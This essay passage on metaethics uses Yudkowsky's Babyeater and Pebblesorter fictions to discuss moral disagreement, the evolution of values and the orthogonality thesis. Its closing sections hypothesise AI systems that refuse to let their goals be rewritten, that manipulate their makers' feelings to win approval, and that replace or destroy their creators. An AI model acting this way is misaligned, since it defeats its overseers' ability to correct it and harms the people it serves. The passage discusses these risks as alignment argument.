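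The novella fits Hare's story badly in one respect: his cannibals have a general word of praise, while the Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". That literal meaning is probably a relic, like "God be with you" in "goodbye", since the Babyeaters give reasons for the practice and connect it with loyalty and sacrifice. If the word still meant only "to eat children", "Is it good to eat children?" would be a silly question in their language, like asking whether bachelors are unmarried.

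### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons rebuilt the argument against a different target, realists who hoped to explain "good" the way other philosophers had explained "water".

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and oceans contain XYZ, a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition. The people there call it "water". Putnam judged that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, since H₂O is what English speakers on Earth have been pointing at. If a visitor from Earth says "That isn't water" and a local says "Yes, it is", both are right, and they don't contradict each other.

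Realists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink thought "good" might work similarly, naming whichever natural property has guided human use of the word. It would name that property rigidly, meaning we would still use it for the same property when describing imaginary worlds where people talk differently. Yudkowsky's "right" is also rigid in this sense, which is why murder stays wrong even after everyone takes the murder pill.

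Horgan and Timmons then ask us to imagine Moral Twin Earth. It has the same geography as Earth, and its people speak a language that sounds like English. They use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, and these words matter to them as much as ours do to us. But a different property guides how they use the words. In one version, human moral judgement ultimately depends on the consequences of actions, while the twins' judgement depends on duties that hold whatever the consequences. The twins may differ from us in this way because they feel guilt more easily and sympathy less easily.

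Suppose a human and a twin discuss whether to break a solemn promise in order to spare strangers a lot of pain. The human says that breaking it is right, and the twin says it isn't. If "right" worked like "water", each would be correct about a different property, and a good interpreter could end the dispute by explaining this. Horgan and Timmons think it is far more natural to say that the two disagree about morality, and they conclude that "right" doesn't work like "water".

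Horgan and Timmons (1996) argued in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that a realist who treats moral words like the names of natural kinds becomes a relativist, because each community then has its own moral truths. Yudkowsky's readers made much the same complaint about him in 2008.

Yudkowsky doesn't hold the causal theory that Horgan and Timmons attacked, since for him "right" names a computation and not whatever causes our use of the word. But his account gives the same result for Moral Twin Earth. If the twins' judgement tracks a different computation, they are not talking about what is right. He could reply that the twins are so like us that they would probably agree with us after enough reflection, as he says about the opponents of abolition, but Horgan and Timmons rule this out by stipulating that the difference is fundamental. Yudkowsky then has to say that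 humans and twins have no moral disagreement when they quarrel over the promise, even though they could marry each other and run a school together. This is much harder to believe about the twins than about the Babyeaters.

The intuition also weakens as the aliens get stranger, which is a problem for the practical-role account. The Pebblesorters use "correct" to praise, to make decisions and to justify wars, so by Hare's test their word means what "good" means. Yet few people feel that a Pebblesorter who calls a heap of 23 "correct" is making a moral claim. If only the word's role mattered, it should make no difference that the word applies to heaps. Perhaps we hear a moral disagreement with the twins partly because they care about promises and pain, in which case the content of their values matters too.

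Philosophers have also questioned the comparison with water. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, pointed out that Horgan and Timmons need ordinary speakers to agree that words like "water" are rigid, and that nobody had checked whether they do. He found that English speakers' intuitions were less uniform than the argument requires. This makes the contrast between "good" and "water" less clear, though it doesn't show that the two words work the same way. In 2013 Jorn Sonderholm argued that intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

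### Whether the intuition is evidence

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Janice Dowell (2014) grants for the sake of argument that most people hear a disagreement between humans and twins, but she denies that this reaction is evidence about what "good" means.

Dowell first rewords the story so that it doesn't assume an answer. Linguists usually count words by their meanings, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money are two words. Saying that the twins use *the word* "right" therefore implies that they mean what we mean. Dowell instead gives the twins a word "R", which works in their lives much as "right" works in ours. Readers then have to judge whether "R" means "right".

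Putnam asked English speakers whether the liquid on Twin Earth was water, which they could answer just by using a word they already knew. Horgan and Timmons instead ask them whether a word in a language that nobody speaks means the same as one of their own. Someone can use "elm" well without being able to tell which words in every possible language mean "elm". So a philosopher can trust our judgements about Putnam's water and still ignore our judgements about the twins.

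Dowell also thinks a theory of meaning is an empirical theory, like a theory in biology, and is meant to explain how speakers communicate, coordinate and collect information. She sees no more reason for semanticists to ask passers-by whether two words have the same meaning than for biologists to ask them whether two processes in a cell are of the same type.

She also argues from how children learn language. By the end of high school, an average child has learned about sixty thousand words, many from a single encounter. A blind child may learn to recognise water by its taste and feel, and a sighted child by the look of the sea, yet both can talk about water. Children also learn moral words early. If competence with "right" included the ability to tell which alien words match it, every young child who could use the word would need a field linguist's skills.

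This is a strong argument against using thought experiments to determine what "good" means, and it defends the fixed-content account against the objections of Hare and of Horgan and Timmons. But it also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the Babyeaters are talking about something else, because that claim is also a judgement about an invented language. If our hunches about such languages are worthless as evidence, so is his, and we would have to study how people actually use "good" to find out what it means.

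### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell accept the intuition that Hare's missionary disagrees with the cannibals, but deny that this disagreement shows that the two sides mean the same thing by their moral terms. Their examples come from ordinary conversation.

One person says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another says, "No, there are two." According to a common theory of number words, "there is one" literally means "there is at least one". A helium nucleus has exactly two protons, so both sentences are true on this theory. The speakers still disagree, because the first implied, without literally saying, that there is *only* one.

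In the helium case the speakers still mean the same things by their words, but two cooks who have just tasted a pot of chili may not. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes. No outside standard settles how hot a dish must be to count as "spicy", and each cook uses the word with a different threshold, so both may be saying something true. They are arguing about which threshold to adopt, which matters because cooks who agree that a dish is "spicy" stop adding chili. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways to settle how to use it. They analyze an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete in the same way, since both sides knew his races and his speed.

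The human and the Babyeater might be negotiating over what to call "good" too. In the story, the species have to decide what will happen to the children, and whichever practice they all agreed to call "good" would have a large advantage. But this can't be their whole disagreement, because the Lord Pilot wants to raise an army to save the children, and he would still want to if both species stopped using the word "good".

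Plunkett and Sundell's account of disagreement itself does better here. They hold that two people disagree only if one accepts something that is rationally incompatible with what the other accepts, which can be a plan or desire as well as a belief. The human plans for the child to live, and the Babyeater plans for an adult to eat it. Nobody can carry out both plans, so the two can disagree about what to do even if the fixed-content account is correct and everything they say about "good" is true.

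Plunkett and Sundell claim that their requirement is necessary for disagreement, not that it is sufficient. It still helps with the example of the fox and the rabbit, which Yudkowsky used to ridicule the idea that conflict amounts to disagreement. The fox has no plan that it could be rationally required to reconcile with anything, whereas the Babyeaters have plans and revise some of them for good reasons, as when they stopped killing one another over honest mistakes.

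*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a commentary on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, takes up a further practical problem. It describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right and what is "right" in the twins' sense, but still has to decide which body of knowledge to consult. A human interpreter who had lived with both humans and Babyeaters for years could face the same problem. If she were holding a child that its parents wanted to eat, she could know exactly what was right and what was babyeating, and would still have to decide whether to hand the child over or run.

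Yudkowsky would tell her to run, because running is right. According to the commentary, a Babyeater could give her the opposite advice just as truthfully, in its own terms. Establishing what the words refer to therefore doesn't determine what she will do.

### The Pentars

Philosophers on all sides have appealed to what ordinary people would say about such cases, but until the 2000s they mostly guessed. Early experiments seemed to show that ordinary people think moral questions have one right answer. Shaun Nichols (2004) told participants about John, who thinks it is fine to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who thinks it isn't. About 78 per cent said that one of them was right and the other wrong. When Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) told people that another participant rejected one of their moral opinions, in 70 per cent of cases they answered that the other person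 was surely mistaken.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that these results depended on whom the participants had in mind. They open with two people who disagree about whether 2,377 is prime, one of whom must be wrong. But two people who disagree about whether January is a winter month may both be right, since one may live in Australia. People who only think about their own hemisphere might not notice this. Sarkissian and colleagues wondered whether people who only think about their own culture overlook something similar about morality.

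In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace finds his youngest child extremely unattractive and kills him. Dylan buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a random passer-by. One of the participant's classmates thinks the act is wrong, and a second judge thinks it is permissible. For about a third of the students, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. For others, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. For the rest, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

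The students then rated the statement that at least one of the two judges must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Three further studies used the same two acts:

| Study | Participants | What it added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 in New York | Each student read about one judge | Classmate 5.4, Mamilon 4.4, Pentar 3.2 |
| 2 | 151 in Singapore | The same test in another culture | The same pattern, but weaker |
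| 3 | 61 in Charleston | Each student read about all three judges | Classmate 5.2, Mamilon 4.3, Pentar 3.7 |
| 4 | 118 in Charleston | The killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian | The judge mattered a great deal, and the offender's nationality made little difference |

The effect is clear but not enormous. The choice of judge accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in the answers in New York and about 4 per cent in Singapore. The New York average for the Pentar is only a little below the midpoint of 4, and the answers were widely spread, so plenty of students must have thought that somebody was wrong even there. In the third study, students saw all three cases together and still answered them differently, which is important because people who see their own inconsistency often correct it.

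The remaining two studies, both at Duke University, used only the Mamilon and milder offences, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday. The first had 88 student participants. Those who read about moral disputes averaged 3.3 on the same scale, while those who read about factual disputes, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, averaged 5.5. So the students did not treat every Mamilon view as correct.

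In a study of another 90 students, Sarkissian and colleagues asked about truth and justification separately. Students averaged 2.9 when asked whether at least one of the two moral beliefs had to be incorrect, and 4.4 when asked whether at least one of the judges must lack a good reason for the belief. Many people apparently think that a stranger's moral opinion can be correct even though the stranger has no good reason to hold it. Neither Yudkowsky nor the relativist would have predicted this odd combination.

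The Pentars closely resemble the Pebblesorters, and what Horace did is similar to what Babyeaters do. If the results carry over, many people would say that neither the human nor the Babyeater has to be wrong. That counts against the realist version of the practical-role account as a description of ordinary thought. It also counts against a kind of relativism on which an act is right or wrong by the standards of the person who does it, since students paid little attention to where the offender came from.

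It is much less clear whether the results favour the speaker-relative account or Yudkowsky's. Sarkissian and colleagues told students that the Pentar thinks Horace's act is "morally permissible". On Yudkowsky's account this is a mistranslation, since a creature that cares about pentagons has no opinion about morality. Students who took the phrase literally should have said that the Pentar was wrong. If they read it as something like "permissible by pentagon standards", they should have said that both judges could be correct. Someone who thinks the content of moral claims depends on the speaker would have given the same answer for a different reason.

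### What later studies changed

Joshua Knobe, who took part in the research, hypothesized in *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, that the effect occurs because people move towards relativism the more they open their minds to other perspectives. This fits some earlier findings that people who gave relativist answers tended to score higher on openness to experience and to be better at explaining views they didn't share.

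Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, offer a different mechanism. In their experiments, people treated agreement about a moral claim as evidence that it is universally true. A participant who hears that a whole tribe tolerates stabbing learns that there is less agreement than they thought, and might reasonably become less confident that there is one answer. This could explain the Mamilon results without assuming that participants imagine themselves into another way of life. It works less well for the Pentars, because it would be strange to treat the opinion of beings who care about pentagons as evidence about whether fathers may kill ugly children.

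Critics have also objected that the standard question poorly measures belief in objective morality, since participants may read "wrong" or "correct" in several ways. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright, who was on the original team, tried to fix this with a new design in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020). Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral sentence depended on both their own moral beliefs and their culture's, which fits neither a simple speaker-relative account nor a simple cultural one.

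By 2025 it looked doubtful that ordinary people share a single theory. Moss et al. (2025) describe research suggesting that individuals treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that they differ about which are which. Several things influence their answers, including how much consensus they perceive and social distance, the factor behind the Pentar effect. So "good" may have no settled meaning in everyday English that could decide whether a human contradicts a Babyeater.

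Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe's *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018) provides the most useful result for the Babyeater case. Sarkissian and colleagues had asked whether somebody must be wrong, which was generally assumed to be the same as asking whether the judges disagree. Khoo and Knobe asked both questions and found moral conflicts in which people said that two speakers disagreed but that neither had to be wrong. Hare, and later Horgan and Timmons, inferred shared meaning directly from disagreement. At least some of the people whose intuitions they relied on don't make that inference, and Plunkett and Sundell can explain why they don't have to.

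### Could argument settle it?

In a LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's metaethics, a commenter said that humans and the Babyeaters, whom the commenter called "Babykillers", would "simply never agree about how the universe would best be ordered". The commenter then asked why, given that, it should matter whether we call their conflict over a baby a disagreement.

Another participant answered that if two people disagree and are both rational enough, they have a good chance of resolving it by arguing, but that arguing won't help if they have different basic motives. The first commenter doubted that every disagreement can be resolved this way, but accepted that many can and that a complete difference in motives can't. They agreed that the distinction was worth making.

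The test bears on what Akon's officers should do. If the Babyeaters have misapplied a standard they share with humans, the humans should write their own two megabytes of argument. If the Babyeaters have a different standard, the humans would do better to bargain, fight or leave.

But the test doesn't measure whether two speakers contradict each other. Two historians can contradict each other about what Caesar ate on the morning he died, even though no argument will settle the question because the evidence is gone. Oscar and Callie may not contradict each other, yet they could settle their dispute if Callie mentioned that one of the guests can't eat hot food. Someone deciding whether to keep talking to the Babyeaters therefore needs to know what motivates them, which a theory of reference doesn't explain.

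The test also gives a mixed result for the Babyeaters, whose motives partly overlap with ours. A human might persuade them to cull more quickly, or before the children can talk, by appealing to things they already care about, but nobody in the novella thinks of an argument that would get them to stop.

Another LessWrong commenter gave a practical reason for still keeping the two vocabularies apart. Humans might conclude by their own moral reasoning that they should respect the aliens' values, and then be surprised when the aliens felt no duty to respect theirs. Using one word for both standards encourages us to expect the same duties on both sides. The Babyeaters didn't fire when they could have destroyed the human ship, so their code apparently includes some similar duty, but the humans had to learn that from the Babyeaters' actions.

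## Whether other minds would come to share our values

In both stories, a species becomes clever enough to split atoms or cross space and still cares most about something that strikes us as mad or horrible. The stories therefore depend on value contingency, the claim that beings with a different history could have had quite different basic values without any error of fact or logic. This combines the claim that evolution could have given another species different values with the claim that intelligence would not bring those values into line with ours. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. The Pebblesorters, for example, know that fish make no heaps, but most of them expect any superintelligence to make correct ones.

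### Darwin's bees

Long before anyone wrote about Babyeaters, Darwin thought that evolution could produce a conscience unlike ours. In *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), he wrote that a social animal would acquire a conscience if its intellect became as active as ours, but not necessarily the same conscience. Animals find very different things beautiful, and he expected them to differ about right and wrong too. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

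The example follows the habits of real bees. Worker bees are females that rarely breed. When food runs short, they drive out their brothers, the drones, which eat honey and do no work. A queen will kill a young rival, even her own daughter.

The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making this brutality moral, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution of the population question". Darwin answered in his second edition that humans had often dealt with the same question by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bee would be any milder. Sidgwick's objection also depends on how the bee is superior. A kinder bee would of course want a milder solution, but if the bee is only cleverer, he needs some reason to think that cleverness would make it kind.

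Sharon Street quotes Darwin's passage about bees in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. People who saw reasons to stay alive, look after their children and return favours left more descendants than people who saw reasons to do the opposite. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might often feel that they had to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

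Street's dilemma is for realists who think moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. If natural selection had no connection with those truths, we have no more reason to trust the values it shaped than a sailor has to expect to reach Bermuda by drifting with the wind and tide. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but Street thinks this scientific hypothesis has a better rival. Parents who felt they ought to feed their children had more surviving children whether or not they were right, so biologists can explain the feeling without mentioning moral truth.

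Some realists answer that survival and the welfare of children really are good, so evolution, by making us care about them, was bound to bring us fairly close to the truth. But a bee philosopher could say the same about the welfare of the hive. Yudkowsky avoids the dilemma because he thinks there is no independent moral truth that our evolved values might fail to match.

### Flour beetles and caged hens

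Darwin only supposed that his bees could think, whereas Yudkowsky gave the Babyeaters a detailed evolutionary history. When a reader doubted that history, Yudkowsky pointed to an experiment he had described in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a November 2007 post.

That post is about biologists who believed, before 1966, that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky explains why this rarely works. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they leave alive feed the cubs of foxes that did not hold back. Restraint spreads only if *C/B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>, where *C* is the fitness the restrained animal loses, *B* is the fitness its neighbours gain, and *F*<sub>ST</sub> measures how closely related neighbours are. If the gain is twice the loss, relatedness has to exceed one half. In one simulation he cites, restraint reduces an animal's fitness by 3 per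 cent, wholly restrained groups do twice as well as wholly selfish ones, and each group has 25 members. Restrained and selfish animals both survive. If either the fitness loss or the group size is doubled, selfishness takes over.

Since these conditions hardly ever occur in nature, the biologist Michael Wade created them in a laboratory in the 1970s. He kept flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly bred from the groups with the fewest adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to lay fewer eggs. Yudkowsky thinks the earlier biologists missed this possibility because they wanted nature to be harmonious.

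The beetles show that selection between groups can produce something as ugly as the Babyeaters' cull, but they are a poor model for it. Wade also bred from the largest groups. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the groups bred for large size averaged 178 beetles and those bred for small size averaged 20. Cannibalism rose where Wade favoured small groups and fell where he favoured large ones. The Babyeater tribes that raised the most adults won their wars, so they resemble the beetles that became less cannibalistic.

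ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a similar result that the animal breeder William Muir got with hens. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, he got vicious birds that succeeded by attacking their neighbours, and egg production fell. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, he got peaceful birds. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), which Wade co-wrote, reports that under the second method, deaths fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent between the second generation and the sixth, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

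The Babyeaters' situation differs in an important way from that of the beetles and the hens because the Babyeaters' ancestors had far too little food for all their young. A tribe that divided the food equally would have raised fewer adults than a tribe that culled. Yudkowsky's readers discussed whether this could produce the cull in the novella.

### Could the Babyeaters have evolved?

The most persistent critic in the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* was Carl, who first asked why parents didn't feed their own young in separate pens. Many animals do something similar, and the Babyeaters can evidently recognise their own children, because the cheats in the story treat them leniently. Separate pens would also require far less social coordination than a cull that everyone must carry out impartially. Yudkowsky replied that evolution often fails to find improvements that look simple,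 and that tending crystal and children together might be more efficient.

Carl's second objection is harder to answer. If a tribe shares its food among all the young in the pen, adults can cheat by laying more eggs and farming less. Carl imagined a tribe that puts 90 per cent of its effort into breeding and 10 per cent into food. It produces 5,000 young, can feed 30, and eats the other 4,970. If a few adults start to punish anyone who contributes too little food, effort shifts from breeding to farming, more children survive, and the tribe outgrows its neighbours. The Babyeaters are already extremely good at punishing one another. If they also punished adults who farmed too little, they would have hardly any surplus children to eat.

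Yudkowsky answered that infants take few resources to produce compared with what they eat once they start growing quickly, so a tribe that laid fewer eggs would save little. The cull might also weed out sickly or stupid children. The first adult to propose a new norm would also look wicked to everyone else, and the tribe would expel it. He compared the Babyeaters to ants, whose workers stop one another from breeding although they are not perfectly related. Another comment in the thread pointed out that sister ants have much less to fight about, since their genetic interests nearly coincide.

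Carl conceded that the Babyeater story contained no contradiction, only "a probabilistic surprise", and he later withdrew his claim that no baby-eating at all would survive in the common pen.

TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide* collects further complaints from readers. One is that a species with hundreds of young should not become attached to each of them, so eating most of them would be no more of a sacrifice than throwing out mouldy strawberries. This matters more to the novella than the arithmetic of crops, because the parents' love makes the cull noble in their eyes. The Xenopsychologist says that the survivors got more care once the culling began, which might explain why parents love the surviving children, but not why they love the ones they are about to eat. Another complaint is that adults chase the young around a pen and eat the ones they catch, so the survivors should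 be the children who were best at tripping up the others. A species that grew up like this ought to be treacherous, but the Babyeaters are excessively loyal.

Yudkowsky freely admitted that he needed aliens who ate babies, "so I wrote the bottom line first", and that he then filled in a biological explanation. In his 2007 post he had accused the group selectionists of much the same thing, "a rationalization of a predetermined bottom line". He would have thought it cheating to describe something that evolution could not produce, but he told readers that this was only a story and that he would have to rethink the whole subject if it came up in real life.

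A novelist is entitled to invent improbable aliens, and some scientifically trained readers enjoyed these. Peter Watts, a novelist who trained as a marine biologist, called their biology "radically cool" in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*. But Carl objected that very improbable beings are a poor warning of how bad the values produced by evolution could be. He wanted a plausible near miss based on something common on Earth. Yudkowsky challenged him to name a species that was both more likely and more abhorrent.

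Street's lions would at least be more likely than the Babyeaters. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs already there, which makes their mothers ready to breed again sooner. This habit needs neither a tribe to enforce it nor selection between groups, which biologists still argue about. Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, says group selection makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it, whereas the 2026 review counted 280 studies that support selection at more than one level. If lions became intelligent and still killed cubs, they might well come to think of it as a duty. So the weaknesses in the Babyeaters' history count against the Babyeaters, but much less against the claim that evolution could have produced values we would hate.

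### What evolution produces again and again

Lionesses nurse one another's cubs. Parental care has evolved independently dozens of times among fish alone, and colonies with specialised workers have evolved in ants, termites, shrimps and mole-rats. Vampire bats share blood with bats that have not fed, and tend to favour those that have shared with them before. These distantly related animals separately evolved similar solutions to problems that would also arise on other planets.

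The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows why one of these problems has a common solution. Suppose two animals get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, an animal scores more by cheating. But if they meet ten times and each begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, both get 30 points. An animal that always cheats such a partner gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Wherever the same individuals keep meeting and can remember one another, selection has some tendency to favour those that reciprocate.

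Yudkowsky accepts this argument up to a point, which is why he expects compassion to be fairly common in the universe. The argument makes the Babyeaters' honour and friendship more believable than their eating of their own young. But we can infer little from it about who will receive the care. Worker bees exhaust themselves for their sisters but throw their brothers out of the hive. An animal that returns favours has no reason to be kind to a stranger it will never meet again, or to a creature too weak to return anything. So we might expect most alien civilisations to have some loyalty and family feeling, but we have much less reason to expect them to mind the suffering of outsiders.

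It is harder to explain how the Pebblesorters could have evolved than how the Babyeaters could have. Pebblesorter philosophers say that the only good reason to mate is to sort more pebbles. A Pebblesorter who also liked sex and children for their own sake would probably leave more descendants than one who didn't, and after enough generations most of the population would share those desires. Yudkowsky's guess about runaway sexual selection could explain a passion for pebbles, as it explains the peacock's tail, but it doesn't explain why the Pebblesorters want nothing else, since peacocks want other things too. His alternative suggestion, that more powerful minds made the Pebblesorters and abandoned them, avoids the difficulty because a designed mind does not have to want anything that helps it reproduce.

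### Would a cleverer mind see which heaps are correct?

The parable is mainly aimed at the belief that a clever enough machine would see for itself what is right, so its builders need not worry about what it will want. The Pebblesorters support this belief with a real trend, that more intelligent creatures make better heaps. But the only creatures that make heaps are Pebblesorters and their close relatives, which already want correct heaps, so the trend is no evidence of what a creature that doesn't want them would do as it got smarter.

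A commenter under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* illustrated the mistake with an example from the physicist Frank Tipler. Someone describes the technology of 2008, but none of its culture, to the cleverest man in Europe in the year 1000, and asks him what people would do with it. He answers that every city must have a cathedral a mile high. We could build enormous cathedrals if we devoted our resources to them, but we have other priorities.

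In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake. There are a few exceptions. A simple mind can't hold a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would soon stop being intelligent. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is.

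Biko's imaginary machine shows how such a combination could last. An expected utility maximiser considers each action *a* that it could take and adds up the value of the possible outcomes *o*, weighting each by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

The machine then takes the action with the highest total. As it learns more, it improves *P*, its estimates of what will happen. *U*, its measure of value, stays the same unless the machine rewrites it, and the machine judges whether to do that, like any other action, by its current *U*.

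Suppose that Biko's machine has 9,191 pebbles, and *U* is the number of heaps of 91. If it keeps this measure, it will make 101 heaps of 91 and score 101. If it rewrites itself to prefer heaps of 101, it will make 91 of those and score zero on *U*. It knows that 91 is 7 × 13 and that the change would delight every living Pebblesorter, but it leaves its code alone because the change would lead to fewer heaps of 91.

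People have no single fixed measure of value, and a machine that mixed up its goals with its beliefs might change its goals as it revised its beliefs. Some philosophers also hold that nobody can really see that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it. If they are right, Biko's machine would lack a kind of moral understanding, but it could still outwit everyone on the planet and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

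Moral realists can also accept the orthogonality thesis. One commenter on the parable suspected that morality had an objective basis but had never believed that all minds, or even most, could discover it, and so concluded that people who build AI should not rely on the AI to do so. Another thought that a superintelligence would at least get bored and enjoy complicated things, because it could not be creative otherwise. A pebble-sorting machine would benefit from trying new methods, but it could keep looking for them as long as that was useful without ever getting tired of pebbles.

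### Knowing the rule and caring about it

The best objection in the comments is that a superintelligence would recognise the rule about primes at once. The commenter added that the machine would never make a heap of 8, 9 or 1957 "as long as they programmed the AI to make 'correct' heaps". More generally, anyone who built a machine that could talk to people would give it something like their own morality without trying.

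The reply was that nobody doubts a superintelligence would know what we want; the problem is that "it might not care." Similarly, a spy may know a foreign country's customs better than its citizens do and use that knowledge against them.

The objection depends on the Pebblesorters having already given the machine the right goal, which is the difficult part. They can't write the rule into its code, because they don't know it. They could train the machine on their history, rewarding it for approving heaps of 2, 3, 7, 23, 29, 101 and 103 and for rejecting heaps of 8, 9, 91 and 1957. This record fits the rule about primes, but it also fits the rule that a heap is correct unless it splits into several equal heaps of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 19. A machine that learned the second rule would match every verdict on the list but would also build heaps of 121, which is 11 × 11.

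If the machine was clever, it might later work out that its makers had primes in mind, but that would not automatically change its goal. Humans have learned that natural selection favored sex because it leads to children, and they still use contraceptives.

The Pebblesorters could also reward the machine whenever it built a heap that felt correct to them. But their feelings about large heaps are unreliable, so a machine that wanted only their approval would have no reason to prefer a large prime heap to a composite one they liked just as much. It would get even more approval if it could change which heaps felt correct to them.

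### The Pebblesorters' own machine

Suppose the Pebblesorters build a machine that does what they would want if they knew more and thought better. This applies coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for human values, to Pebblesorters. The machine examines their brains, discovers that they have been testing for primes all along, and immediately settles all their old disputes.

The Pebblesorters might not be grateful to the machine. One commenter imagined it recommending a heap of 108,301 pebbles, which is a prime number, and legislatures spending the next decade debating whether such a strange number could be correct. Another expected many Pebblesorters to feel that life had lost its point once they understood primes. A third thought they would be thrilled, because their purpose is to make correct heaps, and working out which are correct was only an obstacle.

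Even with the rule in hand, the machine would still have to decide which correct heaps to make. Different goals lead to very different results with the same 9,191 pebbles:

| What the machine maximises | What it builds | Heaps that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Heaps of 91 (Biko's goal) | 101 heaps of 91 | None |
| Heaps of 101 | 91 heaps of 101 | 91 |
| The number of correct heaps | 4,594 heaps of 2 and one heap of 3 | 4,595 |
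| The size of the largest correct heap | One heap of 9,187, with 4 pebbles left over | 1, not counting the leftovers |

The third machine never makes a mistake, but it makes the same heaps as the Pebpanzees. The Pebblesorters would presumably be appalled, since they are proud that their heaps have grown over the centuries. So their considered wishes must give some weight to size as well as number, though the parable doesn't specify how much. They also regretted scattering the most beautiful heaps of 91, which suggests that they care a little about art. The machine would have to find out whether they would still feel that regret after reflection.

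Whether the Pebblesorters wish to stay alive matters even more. One commenter expected the machine to prevent murder, because dead Pebblesorters can't sort. That reason no longer applies once the machine can sort better without them, as in the parody that ends with a heap of 300007. If they eat only so that they can sort, they have no wish that would stop the machine from replacing them.

But the Pebblesorters' philosophers, who say that only correct heaps matter, can't say what makes a heap correct, and they may understand the rest of their psychology no better. A careful study of Pebblesorter brains might find that they also like being alive and enjoy stacking pebbles by hand. In that case, a machine built on the same principle would keep them alive and leave them some pebbles. Whether it would kill them depends on what they are like, and what they say about themselves is weak evidence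 of that.

The prospects are worse for humans. A commenter warned that a machine built for the Pebblesorters would "break our planet up for a prime-numbered heap of rubble chunks". It would bear us no ill will, and it would probably understand human morality better than we do. But it would serve the Pebblesorters, who have no wishes about us, and it could use the Earth's pebbles for their heaps.

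### Nests, and machines that have read everything

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. In this version, birdlike aliens have strong feelings about how many stones belong in a nest, and the correct numbers are again the primes. The preference is a little easier to believe in for nests than for heaps, because a bird's young depend on its nest. The characters discuss whether intelligent beings from elsewhere would feel the same way.

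The book also gives a more specific theory of how a machine might get strange goals. The Pebblesorters throw algorithms together at random, whereas modern developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives developers little control over which goals the system ends up with. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for finding energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories.

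By then, language models had changed the argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge everyday moral situations about as well as most people. Developers therefore had something close to a usable description of human values, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected to be very hard to get. Barnett did not claim that Yudkowsky had predicted a superintelligence would fail to understand those values. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty had always been making a machine care about the right things, and that a model able to describe them did not remove it. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued more optimistically that moral judgements are so common in human writing that a model will learn them early, before it is capable of anything dangerous.

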